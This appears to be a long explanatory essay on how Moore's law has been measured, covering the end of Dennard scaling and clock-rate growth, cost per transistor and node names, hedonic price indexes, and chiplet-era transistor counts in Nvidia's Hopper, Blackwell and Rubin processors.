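With a fixed voltage and a rising clock rate, power per area doubles every generation. Even at a constant clock rate, power per area grows by 40% a generation if all the transistors are in use.

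### Why the voltage stopped falling

Moore recalled in 2003 that chips had once run on 12 volts and then on 5. The industry had meant to stay at 3 volts for a while, but lowering the voltage saved so much power that manufacturers kept reducing it. Going from 12 volts to 1 reduces V² by a factor of 144. Moore suspected that the minimum was around 1 volt, though he noted that he had been wrong about several other limits.

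Leakage was the main obstacle. Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum that once transistors shrank below about 100 nanometres, electrons slipped through them even when they were switched off. Engineers needed a strong voltage to keep the transistors shut, so they could no longer make large voltage cuts. New materials reduced the leakage but didn't bring back the old rule.

Processors already produced about as much heat as their cooling could remove. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at 740 kHz and used about half a watt, according to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (González, 2018). By 2003 Moore was comparing the power use of processors to that of a fairly bright light bulb. Power had risen partly because chips got larger and partly because designers raised clock rates faster than Dennard scaling allowed for. With k = 1.4 every two years, clock rates should double every four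 years, but in the 1990s they doubled about every two. In 1989 Intel predicted that its processor of 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 MHz. The Pentium 4 had 42 million and ran at more than 1,000 MHz.

### The plateau

In February 2003 Moore saw no sign that growth in processor performance was slowing. By December 2004 Intel was retreating from higher clock rates for the Pentium 4, according to Microprocessor Report. Rieber dates the end of exponential growth in clock rates to 2004 in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By then clock rates had reached nearly 4 GHz, about 5,000 times the rate of the 4004, an average doubling every 32 months. The National Research Council also found that clock rates had stalled, mainly because higher rates require more power.

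Forecasts that extended the earlier trend in clock rates were far too high. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* projected clock rates to 2016 from the industry's 2002 roadmap, but Rieber reports that actual growth fell far short.

Sources give different dates for the end of Dennard scaling. Mack says the problems began in the early 2000s. Hennessy and Patterson, in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, write that the scaling slowed significantly in 2007 and had almost vanished by 2012. The dates probably describe different stages, since designers stopped raising the clock rate before the power per transistor stopped improving.

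Processor speed depends on more than clock rate. Hennessy and Patterson calculate a program's running time by multiplying the number of instructions, the clock cycles per instruction and the length of a cycle. Between 1986 and about 2002, designers reduced the cycles per instruction by overlapping instructions and running several at once, while faster transistors shortened the cycle. Benchmark scores reflect both improvements, so they test House's version of Moore's law better than clock rate does.

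| Period | Growth in performance per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 years of electronic computers | 25% | 37 months |
| From the late 1970s, with the microprocessor | 35% | 28 months |
| 1986 to about 2002 | 50% | 21 months |
| 2017 | 3% | 23 years |

The first two rates come from *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, a chapter in Hennessy and Patterson's textbook, and the third comes from their article. The last comes from Patterson's abstract for a 2018 conference talk, published by O'Reilly. It covers a single year, which may be unrepresentative, but their article also puts growth at only a few percent a year by then. House's pace of doubling every 18 months requires growth of 59% a year, so processors fell slightly short of it even in their best period.

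### Several cores and Amdahl's law

Chip designers still had more transistors every generation, but using them to run more instructions at once had become wasteful. Hennessy and Patterson describe a modern processor with up to 60 instructions in progress, about 15 of them branches, where the program may go one way or the other. The processor has to guess each branch in advance and discard the work that follows a wrong guess. To waste only 10% of its work, it would have to guess each branch correctly 99.3% of the time. On a set of standard benchmark programs, an Intel Core i7 wasted 19% of its instructions on average.

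Designers therefore put several complete processors, called cores, on one chip. If the voltage can be lowered along with the clock rate, the power formula implies that lowering both by 20% cuts a core's power to 0.8³ of its original value, or about half. Two slower cores then use about as much power as one fast core and can do up to 1.6 times as much work.

They do that much only if the work divides neatly between them. Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a fraction s of a program has to run one step after another, and n cores share the rest perfectly, the program runs faster by a factor of

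1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

When 5% of the work is sequential, a program runs 3.5 times as fast on 4 cores as on one, 9 times as fast on 16 and 15 times as fast on 64. The speedup cannot exceed 20 times, however many cores are added. Going from 64 cores to 128 adds only 13%, whereas doubling the clock rate would also speed up the sequential part. With only 1% sequential work, the formula gives a speedup of 39 times on 64 cores (Hennessy and Patterson put it at about 35), so more than a third of the computing capacity goes unused.

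Adding cores also doesn't avoid the power limit. Once voltage stops falling, each extra core adds nearly its full share of heat. Processors therefore slow the clock and switch off idle cores, and engineers call the unused part of the chip "dark silicon".

Amdahl's law applies to speeding up one fixed task. A server that handles thousands of unrelated requests can give each core a separate request. Microprocessor Report argued in 2004 that throughput, the total work done per second, is what matters in processor design. That is reasonable for servers, but someone waiting for a single program cares about the speed of one core.

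Whether the trend broke depends on which of the two metrics is used. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, describes more than 40 years of improvement at 1.4 times a year, which raised throughput about a million-fold. He credits about 32-fold of this to the number of cores. Without that factor, the 40-year average falls to about 30% a year, which combines growth of 50% a year in the 1990s with a few percent a year in the late 2010s. The two metrics agree for chips with one core, so an overlap test on the earlier years would not have revealed the difference.

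### Which trends continued

Kurzweil has written that every aspect of information technology is growing exponentially. Rieber and a co-author tested that claim on several metrics, using data up to the early 2010s.

| Metric | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Still growing exponentially |
| Computations per dollar | Still growing exponentially |
| Clock rate | Exponential growth ended in 2004 |
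| DRAM capacity per dollar | Almost exactly exponential for many years, then slower |
| Cost of SRAM, the fast memory in caches | Fell steeply from 1980 to 1990, then more slowly |
| Hard-drive capacity per dollar | Exponential for about 30 years, then nearly flat after floods in Thailand damaged factories in 2011 |

The review's result for computations per dollar uses ratings in millions of instructions per second. These ratings normally add up the output of all the cores, so a buyer gets the full benefit only from programs that keep every core busy.

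Growth in DRAM chip capacity slowed while people still called it exponential. For 20 years manufacturers quadrupled capacity every three years, equivalent to doubling it every 18 months. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once.

House's version of Moore's law, about the speed of a single processor, ended in the mid-2000s. Moore's own version, about the number of components, continued, and Microprocessor Report correctly noted in 2004 that the law had never been about clock rates. But the doubling slowed from its two-year pace. Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said in July 2015 that the interval was now closer to two and a half years (Fortune, 2015). Hennessy and Patterson think the slowdown began around 2000, and they found a roughly 15-fold gap between Moore's prediction and actual chips by 2018. If the whole gap opened in those 18 years,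 transistor counts on Intel's processors had been doubling only about every three and a half years.

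## Cost per transistor and the names of chip generations

Chipmakers kept adding transistors after clock rates stalled, but extra transistors help a buyer only if each one also gets cheaper. Moore's argument of 1965 was about that cost, which is the product of two quantities:

cost per transistor = cost per area of finished silicon × area per transistor.

The cost of a transistor equals the cost per area of finished silicon times the transistor's area. Finished silicon means silicon that carries working chips, so its cost includes the cost of the chips that fail. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, uses this identity to explain how transistors could get steadily cheaper. Each new node, or generation of manufacturing technology, used to cut the width of the smallest feature on a chip by about 30%, which roughly halved the area of a transistor. If the cost per area of finished silicon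 stayed the same, the cost of a transistor also halved. Nodes arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s, which would make transistors 21% cheaper each year, and about every two years from then until 2014, which would make them 29% cheaper each year.

The cost per transistor actually fell faster. Mack, in IEEE Spectrum, estimates that it went from $30 (in 2015 dollars) to roughly a billionth of a dollar in 50 years, falling 38% a year, or halving every 17 months. According to Flamm, chip prices fell faster than shrinking alone implies because engineers also packed circuits more tightly, stacked the wiring in layers and later built parts of the transistor upwards.

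### Why finished silicon stayed cheap

Moore put the price of finished silicon at about a billion dollars an acre, or roughly $25 per square centimetre. Mack explains how manufacturers held it there. The share of chips that worked rose from about 20% in the 1970s to 80–90% by 2015. Wafers, the round slices of silicon cut into chips, got larger, which spread the cost of steps that treat a whole wafer at once over more silicon. Lithography machines, which print the patterns on the silicon, came to cost 100 times as much as they had 35 years earlier, but also worked 100 times as fast.

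Some of these gains were bound to run out. Raising the yield from 20% to 85% cuts the cost of good silicon by a factor of more than four, but going from 85% to 100% can cut it by only another 15%. Wafers also stopped getting wider after reaching 300 millimetres around 2002. In 2005 Intel expected 450-millimetre wafers to arrive with its 22-nanometre (nm) node, but it moved to that node in 2012 without them. Flamm reports that nobody had introduced them by 2020.

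Mack writes that in the decade before 2015 the difficulty of printing small features raised the cost of silicon per unit area by about 10% a year, while the area of a transistor shrank by about 25% a year. Since 1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825, a transistor still got 17.5% cheaper each year. Its cost halved every 43 months, compared with every 29 months if silicon costs had stayed flat.

Cost per transistor stops falling when cost per area rises by 33% a year, a factor of 1/0.75. That is far above 10%, but the threshold drops if shrinking slows. If transistor area falls only 10% a year, an 11% rise in cost per area cancels the gain. Mack thought transistors might begin to get more expensive in 2015. Lithography machines using extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength than the light then in use, were more than a decade late. Manufacturers were instead printing the finest patterns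 in two passes and considering three or four.

### The dispute over the 28 nm node

In 2015 Intel gave its shareholders a breakdown of its cost per transistor, with every figure set to 1 at the 130 nm node. Flamm read these values off the chart:

| Year | Node | Cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 nm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2004 | 90 nm | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
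| 2006 | 65 nm | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 2008 | 45 nm | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2010 | 32 nm | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2012 | 22 nm | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2014 | 14 nm | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Over the 12 years, cost per transistor fell about 17% a year, close to Mack's rate. The steepest fall, 22% a year, came at 14 nm, after the point where critics said the decline had ended. That rate depends on Intel's figures for average transistor area, which show a 38% cut at each of the five earlier nodes and a cut of more than half at 14 nm. With another 38% cut at 14 nm, cost would have fallen only about 11% a year. Flamm also finds it puzzling that the earlier cuts were all exactly the same size, and suspects that Intel used a long-run trend instead of measured averages.

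Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips but pay other firms to make them, all complained publicly that their manufacturing costs were falling more slowly or had stopped falling. Analysts published charts between 2012 and 2016 in which cost per transistor rises at nodes below 28 nm. Some manufacturers agreed, including Samsung, whose director of foundry marketing said in 2015 that a transistor cost more at 14 nm and that the increase would continue. The complaints may have been partly a way of bargaining, but Nvidia and AMD also acted on theirs by keeping their graphics processors at 28 nm from 2011 to 2016 and skipping the next node.

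Flamm says the two sides may be counting different costs. Intel's figures cover processing and probably leave out research. The critics' charts probably include what a customer pays to design a chip and to make the masks, the stencils for printing it. By one estimate, designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million at 90 nm, $170 million at 32/28 nm and $270 million at 16/14 nm. The last increase of $100 million adds $100 to each chip in a run of a million, but only $1 in a run of 100 million. Moving to a new node could therefore lower the cost per transistor for a company with Intel's volumes and raise it for a small one. Moore had set design costs aside in 1965, but by this time design costs could determine which node was cheapest. Flamm warns that the volumes assumed in the published charts are rarely given.

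Longer gaps between nodes also slow the decline in cost per transistor. Intel's 14 nm processors came out in 2014, and the next generation, at 10 nm, was due no earlier than late 2019. Even if a new node halves the cost per transistor, a five-year wait means the cost falls only 13% a year.

### What a node name measures

Names like 28 nm and 14 nm no longer match any particular length on the chip. Intel has said that node names stopped matching the length of a transistor's gate in 1997. The names instead follow the 30% rule, regardless of how the transistors' dimensions change. Repeatedly multiplying 130 by 0.7 gives roughly 90, 65, 45, 32 and 22.

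Intel's cost breakdown gives both the node name and the average area per transistor for the same chips, so the two measures can be compared. If the names were true widths, area would fall with the square of the name, and a transistor at 22 nm would take up (22/130)², or about 1/35, of its area at 130 nm. Intel's figure is about 1/11. Names that matched the reported area would be about 39 nm instead of 22 and about 26 nm instead of 14. Flamm attributes the shortfall mainly to more complex wiring in processors, so the comparison reflects chip design as well as manufacturing. It still shows that node names exaggerate the gain in density, which lowers the cost per transistor, by a factor of about three.

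Companies also name their processes differently. In early 2017 TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, was reportedly making "10 nm" chips for Apple. Flamm reports that many in the industry believed this process was only half a node ahead of Intel's 14 nm. Half a node reduces width by about 16%, which would make TSMC's process 12 nm on Intel's scale.

In July 2021 Intel renamed its nodes to bring its numbers closer to its rivals'. The process it had called 10 nm Enhanced SuperFin became Intel 7, and its planned 7 nm process became Intel 4. The transistors didn't change. The old node names had already stopped measuring anything, so redefining the metric hid no slowdown, but a chart of node names against time would show a sudden advance.

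Density avoids this problem because engineers can count it. Intel proposed in 2017 that manufacturers publish transistors per square millimetre for a fixed mix of two standard circuits, a small logic gate and a larger circuit that stores a bit:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in the gate / its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in the storage circuit / its area).

Fixed weights make different companies' processes comparable, but the result isn't the density of any real chip, because real chips also contain cache memory and wiring that shrink at different rates. Other proposed metrics therefore use separate numbers for the density of memory and the density of connections between memory and logic.

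### Matched-model and hedonic prices

Chipmakers rarely publish their costs, so economists often work from prices, which they have to adjust because the chips keep getting better. A matched-model index compares the prices of the same chips from one period to the next and averages the changes. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how price depends on quality across many chips, then measures how much the price of a given quality has changed.

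Suppose a chip costs $300 this year and next, and next year its maker also introduces a 30% faster chip for $300. The matched-model index doesn't change, because the only chip on sale in both years has the same price. The hedonic index falls, because $300 now buys a faster chip. Tuomi cites a study in which the price of computer processors fell 19.2% a year from 1972 to 1984 by the hedonic method and 8.5% by the matched-model method. At those rates, the price halves in about three years and about eight years, respectively.

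*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) compares the methods on Intel's desktop processors from 2000 to 2013. Intel cut the list price of every chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its release. It did the same for about 60% of the chips it introduced from 2004 to 2009, and about 20% of those it introduced later. When list prices stay fixed, a matched-model index, such as the official US producer price index for processors, barely falls, however good the new chips are.

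Their preferred index comes from a regression on pairs of neighbouring years:

ln P = a + b × ln S + d × D.

P is the price of a chip and S is its SPEC benchmark score. D is 1 in the second year and 0 in the first, so d measures how much prices changed at equal performance. As a fraction, that change is e^d − 1. For comparison, a second version uses technical features such as clock rate, cache and number of cores in place of the score.

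| Index | Change per year, 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 | Halving time, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official index (matched-model) | −48% | −26% | −6% | 11 years |
| Hedonic, technical features | −41% | −18% | −14% | 4.6 years |
| Hedonic, performance, all list prices | −40% | −42% | −27% | 2.2 years |
| Hedonic, performance, first-year prices only | −42% | −46% | −42% | 1.3 years |

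All four indexes agree until 2004 and then diverge. Byrne and colleagues prefer the index in the last row because they suspect that list prices for older chips no longer reflected what large buyers paid, or that few people still bought older chips at those prices. Flamm had compared list prices with prices in online shops and found no break after 2006. But shop prices don't include discounts to computer makers, and according to one report, Intel's rebates to Dell alone totaled $4.3 billion between 2003 and 2007.

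The 42% is an average of yearly falls that varied widely, at about 35%, 64%, 36% and 22%. Without the 64% of 2010–11 the average is 32%, and the last year's fall is the smallest since 2000. The regression also weights performance heavily. Its estimates of b from 2006 on lie between 2.1 and 2.9. At b = 2.6, a chip that is 10% faster sells for about 28% more, so if performance rises 10% at an unchanged price, the index falls by 22%. A plain ratio of price to performance would fall by only 9%. By the same paper's figures, list prices of new chips fell 11% a year and performance rose 29% a year after 2004, so the plain ratio fell by about 31% a year.

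Flamm thinks the finding that prices kept falling at the same rate is most likely an artifact of variables missing from the regression. A benchmark score may capture what buyers want, but a chip's price also depends on its manufacturing cost, which is affected by features such as cache. Flamm's own index, which uses detailed features together with list and retail prices, shows a marked slowdown in the decline. Price declines for memory chips and contract-made chips slowed too.

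Byrne and colleagues reply to this kind of result that an index based on features misses most of the progress after 2004. It implies that processor quality didn't improve from 2010 to 2013, even though benchmark scores kept rising. They have a point, but their own regressions partly support Flamm. Technical features explained just over 70% of the variation in prices, while performance explained only about 45%. In regressions that included both, the performance score had a clear positive effect in slightly less than half of the year pairs. Quality-adjusted prices probably fell more slowly after 2004, though not nearly as slowly as the official index implies.

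Nordhaus rejects hedonic regression because it relies on a fixed list of features, while the features that determine performance change over time. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, follow him and divide price by performance directly. They find that the cost of computing kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, then fell more slowly. But they chose in advance to let the trend change in 2005 and 2015, so their method can't date the slowdown precisely. They also describe a price index based on counting transistors, which shows a milder boom in the 1990s and a milder slowdown afterwards than official figures do.

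Kurzweil objected to hedonic prices as well when Tuomi used them to test claims about the price of computing. He preferred to measure calculations per dollar, which doesn't require estimating what buyers will pay for a feature. He also corrected an error in Tuomi's halving times: a price that falls 32% a year halves in 22 months, not 30.

### Kurzweil's ladder of doubling times

In his 2003 reply to Tuomi, Kurzweil gave several doubling times for the same industry. A transistor cycle is one transistor working for one tick of the clock, so the cost per transistor cycle falls when transistors get cheaper or faster.

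| Metric | Doubling or halving time | Improvement over 30 years at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Feature size | about 36 months | 1,024 times |
| Transistors per processor | about 24 months | 33,000 times |
| Cost per transistor | about 19 months | 500,000 times |
| Cost per transistor cycle | just over 12 months | several hundred million times |

The reciprocal rule explains the differences between these rates. When nodes arrive every three years, the width of a feature takes about six years to halve, so its area halves every 36 months. For transistors per processor to double every 24 months, larger chips and tighter layouts must contribute a further doubling every six years. Going from 19 months to just over 12 requires clock rates to double about every three years.

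All four numbers can be correct, and a speaker who doesn't name the metric can choose a pace anywhere between one year and three. The fastest pace was the most vulnerable because it depended on rising clock rates. Once those stopped rising, cost per transistor cycle could fall only as fast as cost per transistor, which on Intel's figures halved about every 46 months from 2004 to 2014. Intel counted its own processing costs, so the comparison with Kurzweil's 19 months is rough, but the halving time for cost per transistor cycle had still lengthened from about one year to almost four.

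## Chiplets and stacked chips counted as one device

By the 2010s the cost of a transistor was falling more slowly, but chip designers still wanted many more transistors in each processor. One way to add them is to use several pieces of silicon instead of one. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a package is the housed component that a buyer installs. Dies designed to work together in one package are called chiplets. For decades most processors had one die in one package, so it rarely mattered whether a transistor count referred to the die or the package. Now the choice can change the count by a factor of two or more.

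### Why one die can't keep growing

A lithography machine prints through a mask, or reticle, onto one rectangle of the wafer at a time, and a die normally has to fit inside that rectangle. Chip Scale Review (2022) gives the largest exposure, known as the reticle limit, as 33 by 26 millimetres, or 858 mm², and notes that heat and warping also limit the size of commercial chips.

The next generation of machines, High-NA EUV, will lower this limit. These machines print finer lines, but their lenses halve the field to 429 mm², according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Are Larger Reticle Sizes On The Horizon?* Manufacturers can either join two exposures into one circuit or switch to larger masks, which would mean replacing nearly all mask-making equipment. ASML, which builds the machines, is working on larger masks that would allow dies of about 800 mm² again, according to All About Industries'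 *Larger Masks Are Expected to Pave the Way for High-NA EUV*. Without either fix, the highest transistor count on a single die would fall unless density doubled at the same time.

Defects are the other limit. The simplified yield model behind Moore's cost curve also works with area in place of the number of components. With an average of D random defects per square centimetre, the share of dies of area A that have none is

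Y = e^(−A × D).

The table applies the formula to a product that needs 8 cm² of working silicon, at 0.1 defects per square centimetre.

| Design | Yield per die | Silicon used per good product | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One die of 8 cm² | 45% | 17.8 cm² | – |
| Two dies of 4 cm² | 67% | 11.9 cm² | 33% |
| Four dies of 2 cm² | 82% | 9.8 cm² | 45% |
| Eight dies of 1 cm² | 90% | 8.8 cm² | 50% |

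The saving depends on testing each die before assembly, so that a defect wastes 2 cm² of silicon instead of 8. If the manufacturer joined four untested dies, all four would work only 45% of the time (0.82⁴), the same as the single large die.

Designers can make this saving only once. The product always needs at least 8 cm² of silicon, so even a huge number of tiny dies couldn't save more than 55%, and four dies already save 45%.

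Real savings are smaller because chiplets need extra area for their connections, about 8% in a two-chiplet example from SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum*. At the same defect density, a $17,000 wafer yields 30 good large dies at $567 each, or 79 good chiplets at $215 each. Two chiplets cost $430, which is 24% less than one large die before packaging.

That example also assumes that the manufacturer throws away every defective die, and manufacturers often don't. Nvidia's 2026 AI processor, Rubin, is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that runs many calculations in parallel. It combines two dies, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) estimates from a diagram that each has 124 identical computing blocks. Rubin uses only 224 of the 248 blocks, so a die with a few damaged blocks can still go into the top product. Spare blocks make large dies much less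 wasteful than the formula implies, which weakens the yield argument for chiplets but not the argument from the reticle limit.

### How the dies connect

Dies that sit side by side need many short wires between them. An interposer, a thin layer of silicon under the dies, can carry this wiring. Manufacturers can make an interposer larger than the reticle limit by aligning neighbouring exposures and joining them, a technique described in Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era*. In 2020 TSMC and Broadcom announced plans for an interposer of 1,700 mm², twice the limit, according to AnandTech's *TSMC & Broadcom Develop 1,700 mm2 CoWoS Interposer*. Intel also makes an apparently cheaper alternative called EMIB, a small silicon bridge that it embeds only where two dies meet.

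Manufacturers can also stack dies and connect them vertically. Intel calls its version Foveros. In hybrid bonding, a newer technique, copper pads on the two dies join directly, without solder. Intel (2022) reported a further tenfold increase in the density of these connections and called the result "quasi-monolithic chips". If wires between dies become as dense as wires within a die, it gets harder to justify counting each die's transistors separately.

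The most common stacked product is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM dies that sits next to the processor. Nvidia's Rubin package has eight of these stacks, each with 12 layers of memory. Together they hold 288 gigabytes and deliver up to 22 terabytes per second, 2.8 times the bandwidth of Rubin's predecessor, Blackwell, according to Nvidia.

Splitting a processor into several dies increases its energy use. Wires between dies are longer than wires within one, so they have more capacitance and each signal uses more energy. TechInsights' *The Nvidia versus AMD AI Chiplet Battle* describes the trade-off in AMD's MI350 processor as lower performance per watt in exchange for a higher yield. It doesn't quantify the loss, so it is hard to say how much of the saving from higher yield a buyer loses to extra electricity costs.

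The power and money needed to move data rise steeply once it has to leave the rack, the cabinet that holds the processors. In a March 2025 speech, transcribed in Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, Huang says that each GPU in a 250,000-GPU cluster would need six optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light. These would add 180 watts and $6,000 per GPU without doing any calculation. This is a strong reason to fit as much computing as possible into one package.

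Stacking also creates a heat problem. If two layers each produce 50 watts per square centimetre, 100 watts have to leave through each square centimetre of the same surface. Cooling is much easier when one layer is memory, which produces less heat than computing circuits.

Assembly can also ruin good parts. If it spoils 5% of packages, the four-die design in the table needs 10.3 cm² of silicon per good product instead of 9.8, and the manufacturer loses any memory already attached to the spoiled packages.

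### Transistors per die, per package and per square millimetre

Nvidia's main AI processors show how much it matters whether transistors are counted per die or per device. Hopper, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one die of 814 mm². Blackwell, from 2024, has 208 billion on two dies, joined by a 10-terabyte-per-second link into what Nvidia's announcement, as republished by SemiWiki, calls a "single, unified GPU". Rubin has 336 billion on two dies.

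| Processor | Dies | Transistors per package | Transistors per die | Transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (2022) | 1 | 80 billion | 80 billion | 98 million |
| Blackwell (2024) | 2 | 208 billion | 104 billion | about 130 million |
| Rubin (2026) | 2 | 336 billion | about 168 billion | about 210 million |

The last column assumes 800 mm² dies for both Blackwell and Rubin. HWCooling gives roughly that size for Rubin, and Nvidia describes both processors' dies as reticle-limited. Rubin also seems to have two small chiplets for its external connections, so its true figures per die and per square millimetre are probably a little lower.

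From 2022 to 2026 the transistor count per package grew 4.2-fold, doubling every 23 months, almost exactly the two-year pace of Moore's law. The count per die grew 2.1-fold, doubling every 45 months, and density grew at nearly the same rate. The whole difference comes from the move from one die to two per package.

Between Hopper and Blackwell, the transistor count per package doubled every 17 months, while the count per die grew at a rate that would double it in a little over five years. Between Blackwell and Rubin, the number of dies stayed at two, so both counts doubled every 35 months. Three products from one company can't establish an industry trend, but they show how a second die can put a processor back on Moore's schedule while the number of transistors per die grows at half the pace.

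As with single-core chips, an overlap test on older processors would not reveal the problem, because the two counts are the same when a package holds one die.

Transistors per die isn't a reliable replacement, because designers may choose small dies to improve yield. AMD's MI350 has 185 billion transistors on eight chiplets, or at most about 23 billion per chiplet. It is 11% behind Blackwell per package but looks several generations behind per die, although the two products compete for the same customers. Transistor density is a better measure of manufacturing progress, because it doesn't depend on how the designer divides up the silicon.

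Counting beyond the processor itself produces far larger numbers.

| What counts as one Rubin device | Transistors |
|---|---|
| One computing die | about 168 billion |
| One package, processor only | 336 billion |
| One package with its memory | about 2.8 trillion |
| "Superchip" of two packages and a central processor | about 5.9 trillion |
| Rack with 72 packages | 220 trillion |

Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*, reports that the memory adds 2.5 trillion transistors to each package. This probably explains the superchip's total of six trillion, which puzzled PC Gamer. Its article *Nvidia's new six trillion transistor Vera Rubin superchip for AI* calculates that this total would take 30 dies of 200 billion transistors each. The superchip has only four GPU dies and a central processor, which has 227 billion transistors according to Wccftech.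 Two packages with memory plus the central processor come to 5.9 trillion transistors, about 85% of them in the memory.

Moore's 1975 graph included memory chips, which gives a precedent for counting memory. But he plotted each memory chip as a separate device and did not add its transistors to those of the processor next to it.

SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026) gives 220 trillion transistors for the whole Rubin rack. Huang said in his 2025 speech that the Blackwell rack had 130 trillion, of which 20 trillion did the computing. He presented that rack as the giant chip that Nvidia wanted to build but couldn't because of the reticle limit. Nvidia's later technical account of the Rubin platform goes further and describes the data centre as the unit of computing.

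### Nvidia's changing definition of a GPU

Nvidia changed what it counts as one GPU twice between March 2025 and January 2026. The changes show in its rack names, which include the number of connected GPUs. The Blackwell rack has 72 packages and is called NVL72, so Nvidia at first counted each package as one GPU.

In the March 2025 speech, Huang said that calling the two-die package a single GPU "was wrong", and that each die would count as a GPU from Rubin onwards. The Rubin rack, which also has 72 packages, was therefore named NVL144. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap* pointed out that the amount of silicon had hardly changed. SemiAnalysis' *Jensen Math Changes Every Year* predicted that the new count would constantly cause confusion.

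Nvidia was still calling the rack NVL144 in October 2025, according to HotHardware's *Here's NVIDIA's Vera Rubin AI Superchip*. When it launched the Rubin platform in January 2026, it called the rack NVL72, according to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Releases Details on Next-Gen Vera Rubin AI Platform* (2026). By July, Nvidia's engineers were describing "the Rubin GPU" as two dies in one package, so they were again counting the package as one GPU.

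Nvidia has used the number 576 for two different systems. In 2025, NVL576 was a planned rack of Rubin Ultra chips, with 144 packages of four dies each. In Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of its March 2026 keynote, Huang says that rack has 144 GPUs, which suggests that he was counting packages. He now uses "NVLink 576" for a system in which optical links join several racks of 72 GPUs. If those 576 GPUs are also packages, the new system has four times as many packages as the one planned in 2025.

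Counting dies instead of packages can create apparent growth. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) compares 1.3 million Hopper GPUs with 1.8 million Blackwell packages, or 3.6 million Blackwell dies. Hopper has one die per package, so Blackwell sales were 2.8 times Hopper sales when counted in dies, but only 38% higher when counted in packages. Forrester's *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (2025) reported the 3.6 million figure simply as "GPUs".

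Performance claims have the same problem. Nvidia advertised Rubin as five times as fast as Blackwell at running AI models, with 50 petaflops (quadrillion calculations per second) against 10. HWCooling noticed that Nvidia had originally listed Blackwell at 20 petaflops, and concluded that Nvidia was apparently comparing two Rubin dies with one Blackwell die. On those figures, a Rubin package is 2.5 times as fast as a Blackwell package.

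### Whether packaging continues Moore's law

Intel's *Understanding Moore's Law* says the law is "definitely not" dead and lists advanced packaging among the technologies that will sustain it. Ann Kelleher, Intel's head of technology development, concedes on the company's packaging page that traditional scaling has been slowing down, and presents packaging as part of the answer. Intel aims to put a trillion transistors in one package by 2030.

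That goal requires slower growth than Moore's law, since going from Rubin's 336 billion transistors in 2026 to a trillion in 2030 means doubling every 31 months. Six Rubin dies in one package would be enough, without any improvement in the transistors. If the transistors in its memory are counted, Rubin passed a trillion in 2026. AnandTech noted that Cerebras, which makes a processor out of nearly a whole wafer, had 1.2 trillion transistors on one piece of silicon by 2020.

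Intel has also been inconsistent about the unit. In 2022 the trillion transistors were to be "on a package", while Intel (2024) writes of the industry putting them "on a chip". Fitting that many on a chip is harder, and readers who know Moore's law as a statement about chips will assume that is what Intel means.

Defenders of Intel's view can cite Moore's 1965 remark about building large systems from "smaller functions, which are separately packaged and interconnected". The remark supports chiplets as good engineering more than it supports counting them as one device. Moore described the reasoning behind chiplets well, but as an alternative to putting more components on one chip, and he didn't propose adding up the components of the separate parts.

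A better argument is that most buyers care about what the whole component can do. The link between Blackwell's two dies carries 10 terabytes per second, more than five times the 1.8 terabytes per second between each package and the rest of the rack. Software can use the package much like a single large chip. By that standard, it is reasonable to count a two-die package as one device, and much less reasonable to count a rack as one.

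Intel's case is weak on cost, because its own definition of Moore's law requires transistor counts to double "with a minimal increase in cost". Shrinking transistors doubled the count without using more silicon, but adding a second die uses twice as much, and the buyer pays for both dies and for joining them. Splitting a large die does make each transistor cheaper by improving yield, but only by about half at most, and manufacturers can't repeat that saving every two years.

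Others treat chiplets as a response to the end of the old trend. Vinay Patwardhan of Cadence, which makes chip-design software, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Designs Beyond The Reticle Limit* that serious talk of Moore's law slowing began with the 7 nm node. Concerns about cost and the reticle limit then led companies to invest in chiplets. Mack also classed the combining of different parts separately, as Moore's Law 3.0.

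Huang's position on Moore's law has changed with the metric. In 2025 he said that Blackwell produced 25 times as much AI output as Hopper for the same power, and called this "ultimate Moore's law". A year later he said that Moore's law would have given perhaps 1.5 times the performance, whereas Nvidia had delivered 35 times. He credited the difference to "extreme co-design", Nvidia's practice of designing its chips, networks and software together.

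The 2026 version is more accurate. The gain over Hopper came partly from linking 72 GPUs instead of eight, calculating with four-bit numbers and using new software. None of these is a transistor count, so Huang's 35 times and Intel's trillion transistors measure different things. Both companies also have a commercial interest in these claims, since Intel sells packaging to other chip companies and Nvidia earns more from complete racks than from single processors.

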